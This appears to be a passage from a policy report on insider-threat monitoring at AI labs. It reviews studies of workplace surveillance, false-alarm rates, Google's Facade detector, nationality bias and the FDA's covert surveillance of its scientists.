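Revenue rose by more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. Either the software detected only a small part of the stealing or servers worked much harder. Pierce and colleagues think servers who could no longer make as much from stealing tried to make up the income through tips, by selling more and serving customers better. AI researchers don't work for tips, so a lab has no reason to expect a similar increase in output.

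The study is good evidence that monitoring can deter, but weaker evidence for disclosing it, because Pierce and colleagues did not compare restaurants that told their staff with restaurants that did not. They could say only that most managers had let staff know in some way. Still, monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it, and the servers probably would not have changed their behaviour if they had not heard about the reports.

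Pierce and colleagues also became more cautious about what causes misconduct. Their 2013 draft attributed it primarily to management policies, but the version published in 2015 concluded only that it is "not solely a function" of individual differences in ethics and that policies can influence it too. The later wording fits the evidence better, because restaurant servers with a record of theft behaved differently from the rest.

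*Peer Influence in Worker Misconduct* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that stealing by some workers leads their co-workers to steal, and concluded that enough oversight limits this spread. The finding matters less for theft at a lab, where serious cases are rare and secret, but it may matter more for careless habits that colleagues can see and copy, such as the unchecked changes to sandboxes at OpenAI.

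### Less observation and more output in a factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports an apparently opposite result from a Chinese plant owned by the world's second-largest maker of mobile devices. Managers could see across factory floors the length of several football fields, and the colour of a worker's hat showed her job and rank. For the study, three Chinese-born students first worked on the assembly lines for a month as ordinary recruits, and only three managers knew who they were. The students saw workers hide things from their supervisors, including shortcuts that made production faster.

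Bernstein then returned to run an experiment on lines making wireless data cards. He had planned to make the lines more visible. He had engineers hang a curtain between an experimental line and the ordinary line next to it, so that changes on the first wouldn't affect the second. A worker remarked that the line would be much more productive if curtains closed it off completely, so he tested her idea instead. He chose two lines at random, each with a day and a night shift, and surrounded them with curtains for five months. The other 28 line-shifts carried on as before.

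Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 faultless units an hour to 240, while the others stayed at about 218 or 219. Relative to the other lines, the gain was almost 25 units, or about 11%. When Bernstein allowed for fixed differences between lines, the estimate fell to between 14 and 17 units, or about 7 or 8%. His most cautious test, which treats each line's output before and after the curtains as only two observations, gave a gain of 21 units, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 40. So privacy very probably helped, but two lines are too few to estimate precisely how much.

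The improvement is unlikely to have come from workers knowing that researchers were studying them, although that often raises performance. The night shift, which believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, improved its output more than the day shift did.

In interviews, workers gave three reasons for the improvement and rated them about equally important. The curtains let them adjust the line when something went wrong, try out an idea before having to explain it to management, and avoid interruptions without spending effort on hiding. Before the curtains went up, a worker who departed from the official procedure to fix a fault risked having an outsider blame the departure for the fault. Afterwards, workers moved between stations to clear bottlenecks and taught themselves their neighbours' jobs.

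The curtains gave workers privacy in how they did the work, but management could still monitor the results. Engineers saw each line's output on their computers and came when a line stopped. Workers still opened the curtain and asked for help with serious faults.

This helps reconcile the factory findings with those from the restaurants. Restaurant Guard searched existing till records for six specific kinds of theft, whereas anyone passing through the factory could see every movement a worker made and object to it. Recording downloads of model weights is closer to the restaurant monitoring, while having analysts read a team's half-finished arguments on Slack is closer to the factory without curtains. Researchers may respond by moving those arguments elsewhere, leaving the lab knowing less about them than before.

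### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Monitoring can also increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent, according to Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees said they more often took unapproved breaks, ignored instructions, deliberately worked slowly, damaged property and stole office equipment. This could mean that monitoring causes misconduct, or that employers monitor more where misconduct is already common.

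To find out, they asked another 200 employees to complete some tasks, told half of them they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told about the surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour, and less likely to take responsibility for it themselves. Thiel and colleagues call this a loss of agency, which is a fall in *m* in the earlier inequality.

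Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring reduced theft by restaurant workers. They explain the difference by arguing that a shop or restaurant worker who steals in front of a camera expects a specific punishment, while many other workplaces depend on people's own sense of right and wrong. Participants in the experiment had little to lose if caught cheating, so surveillance added little deterrence to offset the lost sense of responsibility. A researcher who copies a lab's weights could lose their career or go to prison, so deterrence probably matters more there than it did in the experiment. The experiment may be a better guide for everyday rules, such as where to store documents.

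Their article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't compare them with the 22% fall in restaurant theft. The result is a reason to doubt that more monitoring always means less misconduct, but it doesn't show that logging access to a file store will lead honest researchers to steal.

### What the meta-analyses found

Ravid, White and colleagues combined the results of many studies, so their findings depend less on any one workplace. In a 2020 draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, they reported that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively, and that monitoring with no explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. The version they published in a journal in 2022 covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. In it, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance,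 and found that it increases stress whatever form it takes.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and reached similar conclusions. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
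| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

These effects are small. Suppose a company monitors half its staff and ranks everyone by stress. A correlation of 0.11 means that about 55% of the monitored staff would be in the more stressed half, compared with 45% of the unmonitored staff. On average, monitoring makes work slightly worse for people, but the average can hide large differences between a narrow system that staff accept and an intrusive one that they hate.

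The figure for counterproductive behaviour is evidence against deterrence, but it is hard to interpret. The category usually includes lateness, slacking and rudeness as well as theft, and some of the underlying studies are surveys, where misconduct may have led to the monitoring. The figure does not negate the finding of the restaurant study, which measured theft directly and followed the same workplaces over time.

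Both meta-analyses mostly concern systems that measure how well people work. An insider risk programme at a lab has a different purpose, so its effects may be milder. That difference would disappear if managers used access logs to find out who starts late or writes the least code.

### Organisational support as a security measure

If resentment makes stealing easier to justify, better treatment should make it harder. Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They proposed that organisations balance monitoring and punishment with measures that give staff reasons to act in the organisation's interest. They put most weight on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe the organisation values their work and cares about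 their wellbeing. Fair pay decisions, help in a crisis and managers who listen to complaints would all strengthen this belief.

The idea fits what is known about motives, since CISA lists grievances over dismissal and missed promotions among the causes of deliberate harm. Coerced insiders might also be more willing to report threats if they have seen their employer help colleagues.

Moore and colleagues' data can't show that support reduces harm. They reviewed past incidents and surveyed a small group of organisations with insider threat programmes, where greater support went with less misbehaviour. Support might be the cause, but equally, an organisation that has suffered several incidents may become harsher, and its staff may then feel less supported. Good managers may also be causing both, by treating people well and keeping systems in order. The past incidents are also weak evidence,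 because investigators who know that someone stole will look for a grievance and often find one, and nobody interviews the aggrieved employees who never stole.

An organisation could test the idea by introducing a support measure in some departments before others, much as the restaurants received their software at different times. The closest thing to such a test is a second part of the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, which varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. This is causal evidence, but only about petty cheating, and fair treatment during one experiment only roughly approximates years of support at work.

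Labs have other reasons to treat researchers well, so they lose little by doing so even if it doesn't improve security. Relying on it for security would be riskier, because a well-treated employee may still accept a large enough bribe, and good management won't change the loyalties of an infiltrator sent by a foreign state.

### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

Hardly any of these workers did open-ended work. A restaurant server has a list of tables and a factory worker has a station, so an employer can measure what each produces in an hour. A researcher may spend three months on an idea that fails. If monitoring made her a little less willing to try it, the loss would not appear in any output figure, and the lab could easily conclude that its programme had done no harm.

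The factory study may understate what researchers lose under observation, since they depend on experiment and improvisation even more than assembly workers do. It could also overstate the loss. Researchers already use version control, which records who made each change to shared code, and many like having colleagues look at their work. They may mind being recorded much less than they mind who reads the record and why. People who study creative work disagree about how open it should be. Toronto Metropolitan University's *The Role of Transparency and Privacy in Creative Dialogues*, which deals with discussion on companies' internal social media, describes one view that openness spreads knowledge and speeds up learning, and another that groups need privacy to develop ideas and take risks. Researchers at an AI lab use Slack both to share knowledge and to develop ideas in private, so monitoring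 it is particularly delicate.

Labs also have more at stake than restaurants. Restaurant Guard's reports averaged $108 of suspected theft a week at each restaurant, whereas a stolen training method could be worth millions to a competitor and matter to national security. A lab can therefore justify more harm to its culture than a restaurant could. But the higher value of the secrets also raises *b* in the inequality, so a chance of detection that deters a waiter may not deter someone with an offer from a rival or a foreign government.

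Serious thefts at labs are also too rare for a lab to measure how well monitoring deters them. Researchers could measure a 22% fall in restaurant theft because it happens every week. If a lab would otherwise suffer one serious theft every five years and monitoring deterred 22% of them, it would prevent about one every 23 years. Nobody could tell from the lab's own records whether the programme was working. The drawbacks of monitoring, meanwhile, arise every day. If it made 1,000 researchers 1% less productive, the lab would lose the equivalent of ten researchers' work each year. That loss might be acceptable to protect model weights but not a repository of data-loading tools.

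The main experiments also predate software that could cheaply read and summarise everything an employee writes. People who accept a log of their file downloads may react much more strongly to this kind of monitoring.

My best guess from this evidence would be wrong for a lab whose staff already distrust management, so each lab should measure its own staff's reactions.

### Features that improve or worsen reactions

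The most consistent finding on attitudes is that staff react better when they know about the monitoring and its purpose. Deterrence also depends on staff knowing about it. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%, although employees who accept a system don't necessarily work well under it. Explaining a system also doesn't make it acceptable to people who find it excessive. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people thought less of companies that monitored heavily and were less likely to accept jobs there. Giving the usual justifications made no difference to how ethical they considered those companies. For labs that compete for a small number of researchers, the effect on recruitment may matter as much as the effect on current staff.

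Keeping monitoring narrow also seems to help. The restaurants looked for specific acts that everyone recognised as theft, and Ravid and colleagues link less invasive monitoring to better attitudes. No one has directly compared narrow and broad monitoring of researchers, so this is an inference from different workplaces. It supports recording access to a lab's few most valuable assets and leaving ordinary discussion alone.

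False accusations are probably among the most damaging results of a monitoring programme. The makers of Restaurant Guard deliberately set it to miss many thefts so that it would seldom flag an innocent server, and it still deterred theft. Even then, managers were cautious and often preferred to talk to staff generally than to confront a suspect. A lab can tolerate fewer missed thefts, since a single one may do serious harm. But it can avoid some of the harm of false accusations by asking a researcher about an alert rather than accusing her.

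In the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, fair treatment softened the effect of surveillance. They recommend giving employees a say in the limits of monitoring, keeping to those limits and letting people see the data held on them. They point to Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require, unless there is a strong justification for going further. These recommendations go beyond what the experiment tested, since participants were treated with respect and received a promised payment but had no part in designing the rules.

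In the laboratory experiment on mutual control, people stopped holding back when the restriction bound both sides. A cheaper option for an AI lab may therefore be to log executives' access to model weights in the same way as researchers' access and have the same people review the alerts. This also has a security rationale, since the EU's Code of Practice already counts senior management among possible insiders.

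## Choosing what to log and when to act on an alert

Monitoring deters people only if they think it is likely to catch them, and staff seem to accept it better when it is narrow. A lab that wants both deterrence and acceptance has to decide which systems to log, whether to record events or content, how long to keep the records, who may read them, and what should prompt someone to review them. The last decision is the hardest because almost everyone in the records is honest.

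### Which systems to log

A lab can monitor an asset, by recording everyone who uses it, or a person, by recording everything one researcher does on the company's systems. For example, a log of the store that holds model weights would record every time anyone reads or copies a file. That log holds a few lines about each of many people, all about their use of the store. A record of one researcher's whole working day could show that she is looking for another job, seeing a doctor or planning a complaint about her manager.

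Asset logs also cover everyone equally. The weight store's log records the chief executive's access in the same way as a new engineer's, and logging doesn't require anyone to be under suspicion. To monitor a particular person, the lab needs a reason for choosing them. That kind of monitoring belongs in a confidential investigation with its own rules and an end date.

Asset logging suits weights better than algorithmic insights, which are scattered across a lab. A lab that tries to log every place an insight might appear will end up monitoring people. It can avoid this by logging only the few repositories on its short list.

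No log would catch a secret that an employee lets slip in casual conversation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the major risks. OpenAI trains its staff to avoid such leaks. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes one training scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work.

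A reasonable first list of what to log would cover access to the model weights and restricted repositories, changes to permissions for either, and large transfers out of the company, within each country's legal limits on logging. Logs of what internal AI agents do also record the activity of the staff who use them, so a lab should treat those logs as records about people.

### Events or content

An event record shows that an account opened a file at a particular time. A content record holds the contents of the file or message. Google's system for finding insiders, Facade, uses only event records. It ignores what documents contain and even whether someone viewed or shared them (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). Google also leaves out personal accounts, general web browsing and meetings marked private. A large company can therefore look for insiders without reading what its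 staff write, although Facade's results, described below, are modest.

Some controls do need to inspect content. Data-loss software has to read an outgoing file to recognise it as part of a model's weights, but it can do this automatically and show a reviewer only the files that match. This is very different from letting analysts read a team's Slack discussions, which is the kind of observation that led workers in the Chinese factory to hide useful experiments.

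Event logs can also be revealing. If a log shows that a researcher wrote to the HR complaints address five times in a week, anyone reading it can guess what is happening without seeing the messages. A lab should exclude such contacts from the data its analytics software uses.

### How long to keep records

There is little evidence on how long a lab should keep its logs. Kantchelian and colleagues trained Facade on one year of records, and a model whose training data ended a year before the test found the most suspicious events about as well as a newer one. This suggests that a year of history is enough for detection, but they did not report results for shorter periods, so it doesn't show that a year is necessary.

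Investigators may need older records. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads only around the time he resigned, some 19 months after the first and eight months after the last. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of the uploads. With a 12-month limit, it would have had records of only the last few months of uploads, enough to discover the theft but not its extent.

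Keeping logs for two years therefore seems sensible for the weight store and the restricted repositories, where they are small and concern few people. For ordinary documents, a lab could probably justify a year at most. These periods are a judgement based on one case and one piece of software.

Records of dismissed alerts need a shorter retention limit. If a lab keeps a list of everyone its software has wrongly flagged, an analyst who sees the same name again may treat the earlier false alarm as evidence against that person. The lab can delete the names after a few months and keep the number and causes of false alarms, which it needs to adjust its alert rules.

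### Who may read the records

Access logs are themselves sensitive. Kantchelian and colleagues declined to release Google's logs because the data would reveal how much the company invests in different parts of its business. At an AI lab, someone who could read the logs would learn which repositories matter and which researchers understand them. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose whom to approach.

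Few people should be able to search the logs. They should have to give a written reason for each search, and the system should record who searched. Someone outside the insider risk team should check those records. Reviewers can usually do the first review of an alert without seeing names. A description such as "An engineer on the data team copied 40 files from a restricted repository at the end of a project" is enough to dismiss many alerts. Line managers should have no access, because they would be tempted to use the logs to judge how hard people work.

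The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association of intelligence agencies, contractors and academics, recommends that IT, HR and compliance departments govern these programmes together. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) also advises that human analysts interpret what the software finds before anyone acts on it. Both are good advice, but the departments can agree on the rules together without all of them reading the records.

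### False alarms among honest staff

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of whom are stealing, and its software catches 90% of thieves over a year, or 1.8 of the two on average. Suppose the software also wrongly flags each innocent person in 1% of weeks. With 1,998 innocent people and 52 weeks, it has 103,896 chances to make a mistake, so it will raise about 1,039 false alarms a year.

| | Wrongly flagged in 1% of weeks | Wrongly flagged in 0.01% of weeks |
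|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 1,039 | 10 |
| Thieves caught | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.2% | 15% |
| Review time at four hours an alert | 4,163 hours | 49 hours |

At the higher rate, the lab would need more than two full-time reviewers, who would look at nearly 600 alerts for each thief. They would probably become careless long before they reached a thief's alert. If false alarms fall on staff at random each week, about 41% of innocent staff would come under review at least once a year. At the lower rate, one person could do the year's reviewing in a little over a week, and about ten innocent people would come under review.

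Even then, roughly six alerts in seven would concern someone who had done nothing wrong. If the software caught both thieves every time, the share of true alerts would rise only from 15% to 16%. A lab choosing software should therefore ask first how often it flags innocent people, and over what period the vendor measures that, because a rate per day produces far more false alarms than the same rate per year.

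Monitoring fewer people also reduces false alarms. Suppose both thieves are among the 150 people who can open the restricted repository, and the lab monitors only that group. With the software that errs in 1% of weeks, false alarms fall from 1,039 to 77 a year, and the share of alerts that are true rises from 0.2% to 2.3%. The lab would miss a thief outside the group, but that person couldn't open the repository.

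### The polygraph at the national laboratories

The United States government faced the same problem when it used polygraphs to screen scientists at its national laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a table of the results to expect if 10,000 employees took the test and ten of them were spies, the same proportion as the thieves in the lab example. The table assumes an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee thought this was better than any real polygraph would achieve.

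| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The agency can choose between these settings, but none gives a good result on both counts. The National Research Council calculated how accuracy, the threshold for failing someone and the proportion of guilty people each affect the number of false alarms for every spy caught. The proportion of guilty people mattered most by far. If investigators already think someone is as likely to be lying as not, failing a less accurate test that catches half of liars raises the chance to 81%. If one person in 1,000 is lying, failing the same test raises the chance to only about 0.4%. A tool that works for investigating a known event, such as AI used to trace a published leak, can therefore be useless for screening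 a whole staff.

The committee concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It said that if an agency used them anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not directly to action against the employee. It also warned that innocent staff might work less well if a test could wrongly label them disloyal, and that good candidates might avoid the laboratories.

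In *Positive and Negative Predictive Values of Polygraphs* (2007), Alan Zelicoff, a doctor and critic of the Energy Department's polygraph programme, wrote that the department and its weapons laboratories gave thousands of polygraphs in the six years after 1999 and found no spies. He treats this as a failure, but it might also mean that there were no spies to find or that the tests deterred them. The number of tests doesn't show which explanation is right.

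An AI lab can often follow up an alert with a better check, which the laboratories could not do with a polygraph result. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but the committee noted that no such second test exists for the polygraph. An analyst with an alert about file access can often find out whether the researcher had just joined the project, or ask her about it.

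### How Google's Facade works

Google has used Facade since 2018, and the published account is unusually detailed for such a system. The software scores each access to a document, database table or internal web service by how surprising it is for that employee. It represents a file by the people who have opened it before. It represents an employee mainly by the people she works with, identified through shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets, and also by her type of job and length of service.

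Google had too few real incidents to train a detection model, so Kantchelian and colleagues made artificial ones. They took real access records and replaced the employee in each with a different one, creating pairs such as an accountant opening a chip design. The model learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, and gives a high score to any new access that looks more like a mismatch.

They prove that, under ideal conditions, this training ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

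lift = *P*(*a* | *c*) / *P*(*a*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the share of all accesses that go to a particular file, and *P*(*a* | *c*) is the file's share of accesses by people with the same working circle as the employee. A low lift is suspicious. Suppose a file accounts for one in 10,000 of all accesses. If it accounts for only one in a million among the employee's circle, its lift is 0.01. If it accounts for one in 10,000 there too, its lift is 1, and opening it is unremarkable even though few people do. So people shouldn't look suspicious merely because they have unusual jobs or read obscure files.

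A second stage combines the scores for each person's accesses over the last seven days. The software groups similar accesses and adds up the highest score from each group. Reading sixty files from one project should therefore raise the total little more than reading one, while opening one file from each of five unrelated projects should add a separate score for each project.

#### How Google tested it

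Fifteen Google employees volunteered to act as thieves for two weeks under supervision. Most were software engineers, and all had shown an interest in security. Each chose one of four goals, and those who chose AI research looked for unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used their normal access, took nothing out of the company and reported afterwards what they had done. Investigators then identified 980 of their actions in Facade's records, of which 325 concerned AI research.

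Kantchelian and colleagues claim that Facade's false-positive rates are below 0.0003% for single actions and below 0.01% for people. At the first rate, analysts would reach the highest-ranked attack event after checking at most three events in every million. Google records about ten billion events a year even after removing repetition, so analysts could still have to check up to 30,000 a year, or about 80 a day. Kantchelian and colleagues judged it too expensive to check single events continuously, so Facade also ranks people.

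Analysts who checked the ten highest-ranked people each day would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Those ten people are less than 0.01% of a workforce of more than 100,000, but that is the rate per day. A lab of 2,000 that wrongly flagged 0.01% of its staff each day would have about 73 false alarms a year, seven times as many as in the earlier example, where the rate was 0.01% a week. It would catch roughly a quarter of thieves like the volunteers, compared with the 90% assumed in that example.

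The test was realistic in that the volunteers chose their own methods and the software had to find them among everyone else's ordinary work. But it favoured the software in two ways. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that an analyst who checked an attacker would always recognise one, and they told the volunteers to look for information outside their normal work, which Facade is designed to detect. A thief who worked slowly over a year might be easier to catch than someone acting for two weeks, because the software would have more chances, or harder, because he might do less each week to attract attention.

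Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect someone who steals files that are part of their job. Facade had been running for about four years when Ding started his uploads, but it apparently didn't lead Google to them. His case fits this limitation because the documents concerned technology he worked on. Google says it relies on other defences against such thefts. Facade also depends on people having colleagues, so it doesn't work for AI agents.

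Since 2024, Google has released the model's code, but not the data or the trained model. Other companies can build their own version, but they can't repeat Google's test without its records. Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) presented the system at the Black Hat security conference in *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2026) published *Facade* in the proceedings of USENIX Security, an academic conference, in August 2026.

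### Why research is hard to baseline

Behaviour analytics needs a baseline of expected activity, which is hard to set for researchers because their work keeps changing. Some people switch projects overnight, as two engineers did for Codex. A researcher whose training run fails may read a hundred files in a week to find out why, then read almost nothing for a month while she runs experiments. At a lab that grows as fast as OpenAI, many people also have little past activity to compare with.

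Facade handles some of this by updating each person's working circle daily, so someone who changes teams doesn't look suspicious for long. It also doesn't need to retrain its model for a new employee. But someone on the first day of a project still has few shared meetings or code reviews with the new team.

The researcher who reads an image team's code out of curiosity is a harder problem. She has no meetings with that team and reviews none of its code, so her reading is the kind of access that Facade rates as surprising. The volunteers in Google's test did much the same thing for a different reason. The software will flag curious people if such reading is rare at a lab, but if it's common, the software will learn to treat it as normal and a thief can hide among the curious. Better software can't fully solve this because logs don't record intentions.

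A lab's size could also matter. Facade was trained on the records of more than 100,000 people, and a lab of 2,000 has far fewer examples of normal work to train on.

### When a person should look

An alert about an asset can follow a fixed rule. If someone copies model weights out of storage without a second person's approval, a reviewer should check immediately, whoever did it. Such events are rare, and an innocent explanation is easy to check. Unusual reading is weaker evidence and should rarely prompt a review unless something else accompanies it, such as a large transfer out of the company.

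Google's test used a fixed quota of ten people a day. A quota gives analysts someone to examine even in a week when nobody has done anything wrong. A smaller company would do better to set a minimum score and accept that many weeks will have no alerts. It could also copy Facade's rule that nobody is reviewed twice within seven days, so that analysts don't examine the same researcher every day because of one unusual project.

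A lab that sets a high minimum score will miss some thieves. The National Research Council thought that a test that caught few spies might still deter others, provided people were unsure what the minimum score was. Restaurant Guard likewise deterred theft while missing much of it. A lab can therefore start with a high minimum score and lower it if reviewers have time to spare.

### Indicators that should not count alone

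Many characteristics are slightly more common among thieves than among other people, but far more honest people than thieves have them. Researchers often work late, read widely, interview for other jobs and have friends at competitors. None of these should trigger a review without evidence involving a protected asset.

INSA recommends looking for signs of disengagement, and suggests AI could find them in access patterns, falling productivity and the tone of internal messages. It calls disengagement "often a precursor to turnover or sabotage". Turnover is common and sabotage is very rare, so even if INSA is right, almost everyone the software finds will merely be unhappy or about to leave. INSA accepts that disengaged employees are not all threats, but still wants organisations to assess every such pattern. At an AI lab, a researcher who argues angrily that a training run is unsafe could match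 the pattern while doing her job well. If people learn that software scores their tone, they will probably argue less.

#### Nationality

Nationality is the indicator most likely to harm innocent people, and there is political pressure to use it. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals, that China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, and that several Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He suggested hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*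 reports that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

Coxon may be right that there are spies, given how valuable the labs' secrets are, but his figure is a personal estimate and can't be used to judge any particular employee. Antena 3 cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China. If the same share applied to the lab with 2,000 staff, it would employ 760 people from China. Even if both thieves were among them, the other 758, or 99.7%, would be innocent. A lab that concentrated on those 760 would also pay less attention to everyone else, including any Americans recruited by a foreign state or a competitor.

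A more careful argument for considering foreign ties is that ties to certain countries could leave someone open to exploitation even if they wished the company no harm. A security analyst made this point to the Financial Times when Google and OpenAI increased their vetting of staff in 2024 (Saxena, *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*). A researcher with relatives in an authoritarian state may be easier to threaten, which is a reason to tell every employee how to report a threat and to help those who do. If reporting a relative's trouble raises an employee's risk score, employees will keep quiet, and the lab will lose its best chance of learning about the coercion.

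Nationality can still affect access for legal reasons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Being refused access under an export rule isn't evidence of disloyalty, so a lab should keep these refusals out of its behaviour analytics.

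#### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice began the China Initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individual defendants. About two dozen were academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The paper argues that the programme shifted from targeting espionage to targeting scientists with any affiliation with China.

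The best-known case was against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors accused him of wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement, all over how he had disclosed his ties to China. A court dismissed every charge in January 2022. None of the charges was for spying, but Chen said afterwards that "you're treated like a spy".

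The pattern of prosecutions had changed before the initiative began. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. The study inferred ethnicity from names, so the figures are approximate. The share of defendants alone doesn't show whether the increase reflects more theft for China's benefit, more suspicion of Chinese people or both.

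The evidence of the effect on scientists who faced no charges is clearer. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey published in PNAS in 2023, questioned 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It linked fear and feeling unwelcome to an intention to leave the country, and other experiences of being insulted did not account for the link. The survey team warned that the results probably exaggerate the harm, because participation was voluntary and the most worried may have been more likely to answer. Respondents may also have given the answers they thought the team wanted.

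Publication records, which don't depend on survey answers, support the same conclusion. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. After the investigations began, scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and they were reluctant to start or continue projects in China. Only two had lost funding as a direct result.

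A lab's programme has less power than a federal prosecutor, but it could lose researchers for the same reason. If Chinese staff believe that the company watches them more closely, they can take their knowledge to a competitor or another country, which the programme was meant to prevent. The National Research Council also noted evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph as if they were lying. An innocent researcher who expects to be distrusted may seem just as nervous when an analyst asks about an alert.

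#### Checking for bias

Removing nationality from the software's data isn't enough, because other facts can stand in for it. For example, a score that counts foreign travel or messages in another language will still rise for foreign staff. Google checks whether certain groups of employees are over-represented among the people Facade flags, and a lab should do the same.

A small lab with an accurate system will have too few false alarms in one year to show whether the system is biased. If it has ten false alarms a year and 38% of its staff are from China, about four should concern Chinese employees, but six or more would do so by chance alone in about one year out of seven. The lab could instead compare the scores of all its staff, or look at the few hundred people who came closest to triggering an alert, which would give it enough cases to notice a difference.

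A decision to investigate can take specific conduct into account, but not nationality. Presenting oneself as another company's chief executive, as Ding did, would be a good reason to examine anyone's access to protected files.

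## Deciding whether any monitoring should be covert

Once a lab has good reason to examine someone's access, it has to decide whether to tell them. Its security team may also want to monitor all staff secretly, to catch people who would evade monitoring they knew about. The case for keeping a single inquiry secret is much stronger than the case for hiding a whole programme. A government agency, two universities and a technology company have all monitored people secretly, and their experiences help distinguish the two cases.

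### What secrecy achieves

A thief who learns of an inquiry can destroy evidence, warn an accomplice, or stop stealing until the inquiry ends. The camera that allegedly filmed Alfozan at OpenAI would probably have captured nothing useful if the company had announced finding the recorder.

Investigators can't test some suspicions openly. If a lab thinks an employee is working for a foreign intelligence service, questioning him warns the service as well. Asking a group of colleagues who leaked a document works only if the leaker admits it. Harvard tried this in 2012 and got no answer, then found the sender in its email logs within a day.

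Secrecy can also protect innocent people. A friendly question is enough to follow up an odd download, but if someone is suspected of espionage, a covert check of the logs may clear them before colleagues start to gossip.

People who know which systems a lab logs can use others, so an entirely hidden programme might catch a careful thief whom a disclosed one would miss. But a hidden programme can't deter anyone, and a lab can get some of the same benefit by keeping only its alert thresholds secret.

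### The FDA's surveillance of its scientists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. From 2007, scientists in its devices centre complained that managers were approving unsafe equipment for detecting breast and colon cancer. They took their complaints to Congress, to President-elect Obama's transition team and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' cases. Newspapers obtained confidential documents about devices under review. In April 2010, lawyers for GE Healthcare, whose scanner had featured in one of the newspapers' articles, asked the FDA to find the source of the leak.

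Six days after the date of that letter, a contractor remotely installed a program called Spector on the laptop of Robert Smith, a medical officer whom the article had quoted. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including his passwords. Contractors also copied his hard drive and the personal memory sticks he plugged in. By the end of June they were also monitoring four of his colleagues, and the last of the monitoring ended in October 2011.

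It is hard to say who ordered the monitoring. The centre's director, Jeffrey Shuren, testified that the FDA's chief information officer had authorised it, according to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a joint report by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the staff of Senator Charles Grassley. The chief information officer testified that the centre had asked whether her staff could do it, and that she took their answer, "Yes, we can", as the authorisation. She knew of no written authorisation. The head of information security called himself "a pass through". The FDA had no policy on monitoring employees, and the *Review of the Food and Drug Administration’s Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, HHS, found no evidence that anyone consulted a lawyer beforehand.

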